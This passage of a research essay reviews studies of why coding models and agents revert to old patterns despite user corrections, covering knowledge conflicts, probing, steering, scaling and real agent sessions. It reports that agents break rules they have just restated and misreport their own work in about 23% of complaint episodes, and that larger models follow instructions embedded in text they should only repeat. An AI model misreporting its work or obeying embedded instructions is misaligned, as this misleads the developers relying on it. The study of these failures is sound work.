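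Another test in the same paper separates the effect of the earlier conversation from that of missing information. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received all the pieces in one message and 59.1% when they arrived over several turns. When the user repeated all the pieces in a final message, it scored only 76.6%. The model then had all the information it had in the first condition, so the remaining gap of about 14 points must come from the earlier conversation. Repeating a correction may also only partly help if the old code stays in the context.

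However, the simulated users only added details and never told the model that a pattern was wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) extends the idea to corrections. After the user corrects an assumption, the agent's plan and half-finished code still reflect the old assumption, so further work on them tends to repeat it.

The effect might also have little to do with the model's replies. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a gap between what users mean and what models understand. A newer replication, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested the role of the replies directly. All five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, scored 14 to 22 points lower on a 100-point scale when instructions arrived in pieces. The researchers then replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged"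 and had the model write its final answer again.

This raised the average score by only 2.7 points and lowered the score on programming tasks by 13.3 points. A model's earlier code therefore seems to help more often than it hurts, perhaps because much of it is correct and the model can build on it. But a single reply can still do harm. Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than with the full instruction, and replacing just one reply improved the result in 63.7% of them.

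*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations, so it comes closer to the case of a user correcting a model. In one example, a user had received code for UMAP, a method for simplifying data with many dimensions, and then asked for t-SNE instead. The model switched methods but kept a distance setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out of the context.

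In 150 conversations, an AI judge found that 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2 (14.3%) had wrongly carried something over from earlier replies. In the largest group, 39 responses, the model stuck to an earlier reply even though the user had corrected it or added new details. Another 30 reused old code wrongly. Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated both groups, along with the responses that had repeated a false fact. The judge no longer found any of the problems. Some would probably have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, so a fairer comparison would also have regenerated the responses with the original replies in place.

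A model that repeats its own mistake may simply be generating it again from the same weights. This is less likely here, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations whose earlier replies came from logs of older chatbots.

### The same correction in three repositories

An experiment could distinguish this explanation from the first by giving an agent the same correction and task in three versions of a repository. Each run should start in a fresh session without an outdated instruction file, to keep out other influences.

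| Repository | Reversions if the prior is the main cause | Reversions if other text is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Frequent | Rare |
| Full of old calls | Frequent | Frequent |
| Already migrated | Still fairly frequent | Very rare |

The empty repository is the most informative, because it contains no old code to copy. Running the same tasks without the correction would show how much difference the correction made in each case.

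Nobody appears to have published this experiment for deprecated functions. The closest study, *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reports 5,625 trials on choices of style. Four agents had to add an endpoint (an address where a program can request data) to a small web application. They had six style choices to make, such as whether to return an ID as a number or as text, and either option passed the tests.

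When the application had no other endpoints, the agents chose the same default style in 359 of 360 trials. When all six existing endpoints used the opposite style, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. They therefore abandoned even a nearly universal default to match the surrounding code. But the prompt in the second case told them to follow existing conventions, which may be why they copied the code much more reliably than Mohammadi and colleagues' agents did.

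The location of the old code mattered more than the amount. The new endpoint handled tasks. When the three existing endpoints for tasks used one style and the three for projects used the other, the agents followed the task endpoints in 347 of 360 trials. With the two styles swapped, they followed the project endpoints in 13 of 360. In one test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, one example of the non-default style in the file that listed tasks led the agent to adopt that style in 11 of 15 runs, while two examples in other files never did. Hundreds of old calls across a repository may therefore matter less than one in the file the agent uses as an example.

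Zhu and colleagues then added the equivalent of a correction, while every existing endpoint still used the old style. A written rule that named the new style and gave it priority over existing code succeeded in 59 of 60 trials, compared with none without guidance. A code example of the new style, without a rule, succeeded in only 38. Sonnet 4.6 ignored the example for text IDs in all 15 runs, even though the example was in the task description and so ranked as an instruction. In four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised the number of successful trials from 0 to 117 out of 120.

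In the ID test, the old style was both the models' default and the only style in the code, but the models still almost always followed the written rule. This is evidence against both the first explanation and this one, at least for the first edit after a clear correction. However, the rule included an explicit statement that it took priority over existing code, which users' corrections rarely include. The researchers also tested the rule only against opposing code, so they can't compare its effect across the three kinds of repository.

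Each trial also ended after one task, whereas the NumPy reversion came in the second file. A rule can last much longer when nothing in the context conflicts with it. Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent sixteen rules once, followed by up to 96 unrelated tasks, and it kept every rule in all seven trials. A study of reversion would have to combine the two designs, giving an agent one correction and then many tasks in a repository that still contains old calls. If other text is the main cause, the old pattern should return mostly in files close to those calls.

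## What happens inside the model when the two conflict

When a model writes `np.trapz` after being corrected, the correction may have had no effect on its internal computation at the point where it chose between the old call and the new one. It may also have changed that computation without changing the choice. The code looks the same in both cases.

A model's behaviour gives some hints about what happens inside it. In nearly every reply, Claude Code pointed out that an outdated instruction file conflicted with the code, but it still followed the file. Some models recommend one library and then use another. But a model writes its closing reply after the code, so the reply doesn't show what influenced the code. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's internal computation.

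### The tools

For every token it reads, a language model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer of the model updates. This running vector is the *residual stream*. Layer *l* adds two terms to it:

*x*<sub>l</sub> = *x*<sub>l−1</sub> + *a*<sub>l</sub> + *m*<sub>l</sub>

The first addition, *a*<sub>l</sub>, comes from the layer's *attention heads*. Each head copies some information from the vectors of earlier tokens to the vector of the current one. A correction a few hundred lines up can therefore affect the next token only through attention. The second addition, *m*<sub>l</sub>, comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time and stores much of what the model learned in training. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

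To find out what a component does, researchers switch it off or replace its output with the output from a different prompt, then check whether the answer changes. They can also train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read a yes-or-no property from the residual stream *h*:

*P*(yes) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by *steering*, which means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model is writing and checking whether its behaviour changes in the expected direction.

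### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked for the capital. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly unaided. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, information from the question reached the last token in earlier layers. In later layers, some attention heads brought in the remembered answer (Paris), while others copied the one from the context (Rome). Jin and colleagues call these memory heads and context heads.

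They then switched off the most influential context heads or memory heads. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, switching off context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off memory heads raised the share of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. So these models usually had both answers available, and the outcome depended on how the later layers combined them. Instructions in the prompt were less reliable. Telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory lowered the share of remembered answers from 59.2% to 12.5%, though GPT-2 XL was never trained to follow instructions.

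In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continued with the new answer, here "Google", in 96% of cases. Two of its attention heads strongly favoured the old answer, "Apple", mainly by lowering the score of "Google" when they attended to that word in the prompt. Multiplying these heads' attention to "Google" by five raised the share of "Apple" answers from 4% to 50%. In this model, then, the old answer could win because attention to the new answer lowered the new answer's score.

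The details do not carry over well to newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, but on Llama 3.1 8B, changing the most influential heads only raised the share of factual answers from 15% to 22%. They also found that GPT-2 small gave the factual answer in 50% of cases instead of 5% when the second sentence was a question. Much of what looked like following the prompt was probably a habit of finishing a repeated sentence in the same way.

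The division between memory heads and context heads is also not strict. Fouilhé and colleagues cite later work in which the two swapped roles after a slight change in the conflict, and *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that one component can carry both kinds of information. A current coding model therefore probably doesn't have a few "habit heads" that its developers could simply remove.

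### How far a correction moves the answer

Besides the susceptibility score mentioned under the first explanation, Du and colleagues define a persuasion score, which measures how far a single context changes a model's probabilities, even if its output stays the same. For a context *c*, a question *q* and possible answers *a*, it is

ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σ<sub>a</sub> *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) log [*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)]

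where *p*(*a* | *q*) is the answer's probability averaged over contexts. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over all contexts:

χ(*q*) = Σ<sub>c</sub> *p*(*c*) ψ(*c*, *q*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model normally assigns probabilities of 90% to `np.trapz` and 10% to `np.trapezoid`, and that a correction changes these to 60% and 40%. With natural logarithms, the persuasion score is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The model would still write `np.trapz` under greedy decoding, but a correction that left the probabilities unchanged would have scored 0.

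Du and colleagues report a result relevant to corrections that only forbid something. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, statements of the form "The capital of X is not Y" differed significantly in persuasiveness from "The capital of X is Y" for 74% of the open question types. The negated statements were more persuasive for some questions and less persuasive for others.

The score also doesn't measure the direction of the change, so a correction that made the old call *more* likely would get a positive score too. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a targeted score, which measures how far a context moves the model's answers towards a chosen one. For a coding correction, the target would be the new call.

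### Bans on a single word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used a word it had been told not to use. The model had to complete each of 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is", with one word other than the natural answer. It used the banned word in 5% of samples when that word's prior probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more.

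Rana then compared cases where the model obeyed the ban (successes) with cases where it didn't (failures). For words the model was already very likely to use, the banned word in the instruction received 1.2% of the model's attention in the successes and 1.1% in the failures, so a lack of attention doesn't explain the failures. Without the ban, the model gave the word almost the same probability in both groups (93% and 94%). With the ban, the probability fell to 22% in the successes but only to 86% in the failures. The two groups separated only in the last six of the model's 28 layers, where the feed-forward networks pushed towards the banned word in both groups, but more strongly in the failures.

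The 624 prompts that failed under greedy decoding fall into three groups:

| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Raised it | 27% |
| Lowered it by more than 10 points | 40% |
| Lowered it by at most 10 points | 33% |

In the first group, the model seems to have registered the word without the "do not". In the second, it registered the ban, but the word's prior was too strong. In the third, the model may have registered the ban even though it appears not to have. If a ban lowers a probability from 99.9% to 95%, it cuts the odds by a factor of about 50, but Rana's measure still puts the case in this group. Log-odds would have been a better scale.

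Rana also replaced the residual stream under the ban with the one from the same prompt without the ban. In cases where the model had obeyed the ban, this brought the banned word back, mostly when the replacement was in the last two layers. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the vector after the final layer directly determines the output. The task also differs from correcting code, because the question about France has no good one-word answer except the banned one, while a user who bans `np.trapz` leaves the model a good alternative.

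### Invented deprecations in code

Bae and colleagues brought these methods to code, applying the procedure from the first section to Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on short Python problems from the EvalPlus collection. Some of the invented statements declared a function from the model's own answer deprecated and removed. Others did the same for an operator, and a third kind named a replacement with an identical implementation, such as `new_sorted` for `sorted`.

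The models mostly kept their old code:

| Statement | Model | Parametric | Conflicting | Both functions or neither | Conflicting and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 1B | 94.9% | 5.1% | – | 1.3% |
| | 3B | 84.4% | 15.6% | – | 11.1% |
| | 8B | 82.6% | 17.4% | – | 14.1% |
| Function replaced | 1B | 83.3% | 1.9% | 14.8% | 0% |
| | 3B | 75.8% | 9.4% | 14.8% | 4.1% |
| | 8B | 52.2% | 25.7% | 22.1% | 14.1% |
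| Operator removed | 1B | 94.7% | 5.3% | – | 0.7% |
| | 3B | 91.9% | 8.1% | – | 5.0% |
| | 8B | 89.4% | 10.6% | – | 6.9% |

As in the first section, "conflicting" means the code obeyed the statement. The researchers checked whether such code was correct by making the removed function raise an error, mapping any replacement back to the original, and running the tests.

Bae and colleagues conclude that naming a replacement may make a model less likely to succeed. In the two smaller models, it lowered the share of answers that were both obedient and correct. In the 8B model that share stayed at 14.1%, but obedience rose, so only 55% of the obedient answers were correct, compared with 81% when the statement named no replacement. The studies in which naming a replacement helped a great deal used real functions that the models had often seen, whereas no model had ever seen `new_sorted`, which may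 explain why the results seem to conflict. Naming `new_sorted` still cut the 8B model's purely parametric answers from 83% to 52%.

The "both" answers deserve more attention than the paper gives them. In 13.8% of its answers to replacement statements, the 8B model used both the new name and the old function. The new name could only have come from the statement, so the model had clearly registered that part of the correction and still wrote the old call. If the conflicting answers are included, the new name appeared in about 40% of the model's answers, and about a third of these also contained the old function. In some of the "both" answers, the model may have combined the two deliberately, for instance by defining `new_sorted` with a call to `sorted`.

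#### What the probes detected

Bae and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish parametric from conflicting cases, using the residual stream at the first token of the answer. Probes trained and tested on code were at least 95% accurate by the fourth layer of every model and reached 100% in later layers.

Those numbers are less impressive than they look, because the probes seem to have learned to recognise which prompts contained a conflict, not which source the answer would follow. The code data was split evenly between 234 prompts with a conflict and 234 without one, whereas the models' answers were overwhelmingly parametric. The word "deprecated" might be enough to identify a prompt with a conflict, especially so early in the model. A simple check would be to train a classifier on the text alone, as *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does with word frequencies and prompt length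 in a study of whether models will answer correctly.

A harder test took probes trained only on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and applied them to code, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best result was 80.65%, at layer 20 of the 8B model. Layers 21 and 19 reached 72.7% and 63.1%, but nearly all the other layers stayed between 49% and 52%. In the 3B model, the best layer reached only 60.2%, and the probe at another layer was right just 28.4% of the time. Reversing that probe's answers would make it 71.6% accurate, so the layer does hold relevant information, but the signal is reversed in code.

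Bae and colleagues tested every layer and reported the highest figure, which inflates the result a little, although the good results in neighbouring layers make pure luck unlikely. The result is some evidence that the 8B model represents conflicts between the context and what it learned in training in a similar way for facts and code. A later study, *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), also found that a linear classifier can detect conflicts in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, and reproduced the main trends in the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Neither study shows that the model still represents a correction when it reverts, possibly hundreds of lines later.

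#### Steering towards the correction

For steering, the researchers took the average residual stream with a conflict (*u*) and without one (*v*), and projected the difference onto the probe's weights θ:

*s* = ((*u* − *v*) · θ) θ / ‖θ‖

They added *s* to push the model towards its parametric knowledge and subtracted it to push the model towards the context. The success rate is the percentage of answers that switched to the intended source, among those that weren't already following it. With a probe trained on the factual questions, steering the 8B model's code had a success rate of 25.0% towards the old pattern, 9.2% towards the correction and 12.6% overall.

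The paper's abstract presents this 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but its results table gives 0.126 as the plain success rate and has no baseline. Adding a random vector of the same size might also have changed some answers, so the real gain could be smaller. If the probe had found the signal that determines whether the model follows its habit or the correction, steering towards the correction would probably have worked in more than one case in eleven.

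### Were the models right to ignore the statements?

The main objection to this experiment is that the corrections were false. Python has not removed `sorted` and is very unlikely to remove the plus sign, so a model that ignores such claims may be showing good judgement. When the 8B model was told that a function had been removed, three quarters of its answers contained code that still used the function and passed the original tests. That code would have worked in ordinary Python.

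Studies of factual questions provide some support for this. Sun and colleagues found that models relied more on their own knowledge when a contradicting passage was less plausible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) likewise attributes the gap between Longpre and colleagues' results and those of Xie and colleagues to the quality of the evidence. In Bae and colleagues' test, the 8B model obeyed claims about operators least, and those claims were also the least believable. But the low obedience could also be because operators are harder to avoid and their priors are probably higher.

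Other results suggest that models are poor at judging what to believe. The models that followed wrong bug diagnoses could often recognise them as wrong when asked. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B trusted sources with impossible statistics almost as much as those with valid ones, whether or not they used reasoning. In Bae and colleagues' factual test, the 8B model accepted a false Olympic winner in 77% of cases. Adding the explanation that the International Olympic Committee had changed the result after a doping scandal did not increase acceptance, which was 74%.

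Bae and colleagues could have tested the objection, because in some of their statements they asked the model to work in a language that is like Python except for the missing function. That framing makes no false claim, so a model using good judgement has no reason to reject it. If the model obeyed much more often in those cases, the objection would be right, but the paper doesn't report them separately. Until someone does, its high parametric rates are a poor estimate of how often models ignore true corrections. The objection has less force against Rana's results, because "do not use this word" is an instruction and can't be false.

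### When the reasoning states the rule

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which show more directly whether they registered an instruction. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changed a condition in well-known maths problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. In the puzzle about breeding rabbits, for example, the rabbits became "permanently infertile". A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and produced the familiar Fibonacci sequence.

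To separate the two kinds of failure, another model judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of reasoning reflected the changed condition. Jang and colleagues then calculated accuracy only for those cases:

p-pass@1 = correct answers that reflect the condition / all answers that reflect the condition

On modified competition problems, QwQ-32B registered the condition more often than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its counterpart without long reasoning (82% against 76%). But on the problems where it registered the condition, QwQ-32B still got about half of them wrong (49% correct, against 59% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct). The error margins overlap, so the comparison is only suggestive, and some of the wrong answers were probably ordinary maths mistakes.

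Recent agents do something similar. In 87 of 98 sampled rule violations from *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in realistic workplaces, the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. In *MetaAct* (2026), a program blocked any action that broke a rule, showed the agent the exact rule and gave it two more tries. The agent corrected itself in 88% of cases in a simulated online shop but in only about 35% in a simulated science environment. When it failed, it can hardly have overlooked the rule it had just been shown, but it may not have known what else to do.

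*TellOnce* (2026) found 142 cases in 32 long transcripts where a coding agent violated a user's correction. It uses the term "access–compliance gap" for cases where the agent has access to the correction but still violates it. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) includes a category of error in which the model claims one approach in its reasoning and then implements another. An agent that follows a rule at first has clearly registered it, but may still become less likely to follow it. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote, although the decline was uneven. At that rate, the odds would halve after twelve functions.

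These cases suggest that models don't usually overlook corrections, but a model can state a rule without applying it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) argues that agents generally carry out the decisions they state, and that the error comes earlier, when they draw the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. A coding model could write "NumPy removed `np.trapz`" but never conclude that its next line needs a different call, so the rule would have little effect on which call it chose.

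### The measurement that would settle it

*ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, separates failures where the agent did not perceive a constraint from those where it perceived the constraint but gave it a lower priority. This classification relies on a judgement about the agent's behaviour, which can't show what the model computed if the agent never mentioned the constraint.

The decisive measurement would be the log-odds of the old call against the new one at the token where they diverge, in sessions where the model reverted. Researchers would need a model with open weights, or access to a closed one, and a true correction such as the one about `np.trapz`. They would run the model up to that token with and without the correction, keeping the rest of the context the same. The difference in log-odds would be the correction's effect at that token.

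A probe would add a second piece of information, whether the correction is present in the residual stream at all. To stop it from merely detecting the word "removed", its training data should include prompts with the same wording about a different function. Together, the two measurements distinguish three cases:

| Probe finds the correction | Log-odds of the old call | What happened |
|---|---|---|
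| No | Unchanged | The model did not register it |
| Yes | Unchanged | The information was there, but the model did not apply it to this call |
| Yes | Lower, but still above zero | The prior or other text outweighed it |

The middle case would include a model that took the correction to apply to the first file only. The table assumes greedy decoding.

A last step would be to check whether the model uses the information the probe found. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) does this for a different problem, first probing whether a model internally encodes which step of a task went wrong, then testing whether bringing out that information improves the model's answers. For corrections, researchers could take the probed signal from the file where the model complied and add it in the file where it reverted. If the model then wrote `np.trapezoid`,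 and a random vector of the same size had no such effect, the signal would be part of why the model complies. Nobody appears to have done this for a real deprecated function.

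## Do larger and newer models revert less?

A larger model generally follows instructions better than a smaller one, which should make corrections more effective. But it has also learned its training data more thoroughly, so it may start with a stronger prior for the old pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a small model using an old call rather than the new one are 20 to 1, and a correction cuts them by a factor of 10, to 2 to 1. A larger model starts at 1,000 to 1, and the correction cuts its odds by a factor of 200, to 5 to 1. The larger model responds much more strongly to the correction but is still more likely to use the old call than the small model is. If the correction had cut its odds by a factor of 5,000, they would be 5 to 1 in favour of the new call.

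Earlier results are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that their one-line comment worked far more often with larger models, and Bae and colleagues found that their 8B model followed invented removals more often than their 1B model did. But in Longpre and colleagues' question-answering tests, larger models returned to the memorised answer more often.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report on a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as developers train them with more computing power. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes. Three of the winning tasks work much like a correction, because the prompt asks for something that contradicts a strong prior:

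| Task | Example prompt | Right answer | Habitual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios" | prios | priors |
| Memo Trap | Write a quote that ends in "heavy": "Absence makes the heart grow" | heavy | fonder |
| Redefine | Redefine π as 462, then give its first digit | 4 | 3 |

The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two answers and counted the more probable one as its choice, instead of having the model write freely.

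On Redefine, the largest model in every series did worse than the smallest. On Memo Trap, performance fell steadily with size in most series, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the misspelling, while larger ones more often wrongly fixed it. This decline was steeper in two series given extra training on human ratings, which is meant to make models better at following instructions.

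McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. However, a small model may score well because it never properly learned how the proverb ends, rather than because it follows instructions better. With little to override, it can do well by copying a word from the prompt.

The trends also did not all continue. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which took about five times as much computing power to train as any model in the original contest. These are the percentages of right answers:

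| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B with an added example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.4 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 57.8 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 69.1 |

Performance on the first two tasks fell and then partly recovered, while Redefine kept getting worse. Wei and colleagues speculate that medium-sized models have learned the habitual answer but can't yet set it aside, and that the largest models can. But without the added example, the 540B model still did worse than the 1B model on all three tasks.

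The last column shows that a single example of the task done correctly eliminated the decline on Redefine. So the largest model could use the new definition more often than its first score suggested, and whether it did depended heavily on the prompt.

Better instruction following can also cause errors. In another of the prize tasks, the model had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Beyond a certain size, models got worse at this, apparently because they started to follow those instructions. Coding agents may similarly follow outdated instruction files.

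### Swapped functions in Python

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, created a similar conflict in code. Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions, so a single line can make `min` and `max` trade places:

```python
min, max = max, min

def highest(scores):
    return min(scores)    # correct after the swap
```

Without the first line, the correct body would be `return max(scores)`, which is also the kind of code that appears often in a model's training data. The researchers took 1,000 functions from public repositories, added a line above each that swapped two built-ins, and compared the probability of the original body with that of the correctly swapped one.

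Every model preferred the wrong body in every case, so accuracy was 0% at all sizes, but the strength of the preference could still show an effect of size. In three families trained mainly on ordinary text, including GPT-3, the preference for the wrong body grew with size (correlations of 0.94 to 0.97). In the CodeGen family, which Salesforce trained for programming, size made little difference. In OpenAI's Codex models, the preference weakened with size, but there were only two models.

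The researchers also showed chat models both versions of a program and asked which was correct. Guessing would have been right half the time. Anthropic's two Claude models were right in 10 to 18% of cases, with the larger one doing better, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were right in less than 4%. The models consistently picked the familiar program, so they were evidently not confused about the two.

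This is probably the clearest demonstration that scale alone didn't weaken a coding habit in models of that time. It is a harsh test, though, because the swap makes every familiar use of both names wrong, whereas banning `np.trapz` leaves `np.trapezoid` with its usual meaning. The prompt also doesn't describe the swap in words. A comment describing it would have made the test much closer to a user's correction.

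### Redefined constants and a game with changing rules

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (*Pitfalls of Scale*, 2025) extended the Redefine task to 18 models from families such as Llama, Mistral and Claude. They redefined 15 constants, either to a new number or to the value of another constant, and asked questions of increasing difficulty. They counted an answer as "anchored" if it was right under the usual definition but wrong under the new one.

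On the hardest questions with the most extreme swaps, the three Llama models gave anchored answers for three (8B), five (70B) and eight (405B) of the 15 constants, or 20%, 33% and 53%. When the researchers instead assigned a negative or otherwise absurd number and asked an easy question, the 405B model gave no anchored answers in free-form replies.

The measure favours weak models. A model can only give an anchored answer if it can work out the usual answer, and an 8B model will fail at more of the hard physics questions whichever definition it uses. A better measure would count only the questions each model had answered correctly before the redefinition. Some of the hard questions are also ambiguous. One redefines π as Planck's constant and asks for the Earth's surface area, and a sensible reader might reply that the redefinition doesn't change the Earth's size.

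In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that the form of a rule can reverse the effect of model size. They used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player can change rules such as "Wall is Stop". In 45 situations, they measured the probability of the move that fits the current rules minus the probability of the move that fits ordinary expectations. A positive number means the model favoured the current rules.

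| Model | Rules in prose | Rules as code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.16 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Larger models relied more on their expectations when the rules were in prose, but more on the rules when they were written as variable assignments. Xu and colleagues argue that code removes the usual associations of words like "wall". If the same effect applied to corrections, large models would probably follow `replacements = {"np.trapz": "np.trapezoid"}` more reliably than a sentence.

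There are reasons to doubt it. The best score in the table belongs to a 0.6-billion-parameter model reading prose, and such a small model probably didn't understand the game best. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' test also wrote the swap as code, and the swap had no visible effect on any model's choice. The two tests differ, though, in what the model had to produce. Models have no strong prior for a move such as "left", but they have a very strong one for calling `max` to get the highest score. A coding correction usually has to work against a strong prior like that.

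### Does reasoning help?

Many newer models reason at length before they answer. This can make them worse at overriding a habit, even though it should give them a chance to notice it and stop. Jang and colleagues compared models with and without long reasoning on 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered maths problems. Among puzzle answers where the model had registered the changed condition, Qwen3-235B was right 74% of the time without long reasoning and 38% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 80% to 66%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed (70% and 69%).

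Size made almost no difference here. The much smaller Qwen3-32B had practically the same puzzle scores as Qwen3-235B in both modes.

Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on altered competition problems from 33% to 54%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 75% to 31%. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) also presents tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason.

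The opposite result comes from Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*. Their 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, ask for things that contradict the conventions of post-training, such as advice without lists or an answer with deliberate typing errors. Larger and reasoning models generally did better. Two of the eight categories are close to coding corrections: "Code without Comments" and a category where the instructions change partway through. The English scores for six of the models were:

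| Model | All categories | Code without comments | Instructions changed partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | 76% | 83% | 85% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 74% | 84% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 67% | 80% | 61% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54% | 80% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 83% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 40% | 85% | 59% |

The overall scores vary widely, but all six models score within about five points of each other when asked to write code without comments. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, did as well as o3. More capable models therefore had no clear advantage on this habit, and even the best failed about one time in seven. Some of those failures may have nothing to do with comments, because the prompt in one published example also requires variable names made of one letter and one number, and forbids any text outside the code block.

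The two studies' results probably differ because the conflict is in a different place in each. Jang and colleagues changed a condition in a famous problem, so a model that starts to reason may soon be working through the well-known solution to the original. In *Inverse IFEval*, the unusual request is an explicit instruction about the answer, and reasoning lets the model check its answer against that instruction. A user's correction is also an explicit instruction, so I expect the *Inverse IFEval* result to be the better guide for coding.

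### Complaints in 20,574 real sessions

These tests all use invented conflicts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 20,574 sessions of developers using coding agents on 1,639 repositories. Most sessions came from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions with command-line agents.

The researchers looked for "misalignment", meaning any breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects to what it did. GPT-5.4 identified 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass discarded those without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

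The most common problem, in 38.33% of episodes, was that the agent violated an explicit constraint. It misread the developer's intent in 26.95% and misreported its own work in 22.58%. In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. A resolution was visible in the log in just 1,504 cases, and in 91.49% of those the agent fixed the problem only after the developer pushed back.

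Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes fell significantly, by about 12 per 100 user turns on the fitted line. Newer models may not account for all of this drop, because developers also changed how they used agents. Command-line sessions, which are concentrated in the later months, had only 5.1 episodes per 100 turns, compared with 13.2 for sessions in a code editor. A complete switch from editors to the command line would by itself lower the rate by about eight episodes per 100 turns.

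Over the same period, constraint violations made up a growing share of episodes, both in editors and on the command line. Their share could grow even if violations became less frequent, as long as other problems, such as faulty code, declined faster. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 turns while the share involving violations rose from 30% to 45%, violations would have fallen from 3 to 2.25 per 100 turns. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more reliably than it rewards respect for a developer's constraints, which fits the third explanation.

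Rates also depend heavily on what counts as a complaint. According to Tang and colleagues, SWE-chat found that users pushed back in 41% of turns, interrupted the agent in 5%, and kept only 44% of its code in their final commits. The 41% figure is about eight times the rate of episodes in command-line sessions, but the two are only roughly comparable because one episode can span several turns.

### How often a default was to blame

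Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 label the causes of each episode. An episode could have more than one:

| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Agent failed to follow a clearly received instruction (residual category) | 36.49% |
| Cause not clear from the log | 26.85% |
| Unclear or incomplete instruction | 15.36% |
| Agent acted before it knew enough about the project | 11.11% |
| Agent went beyond the request | 9.47% |
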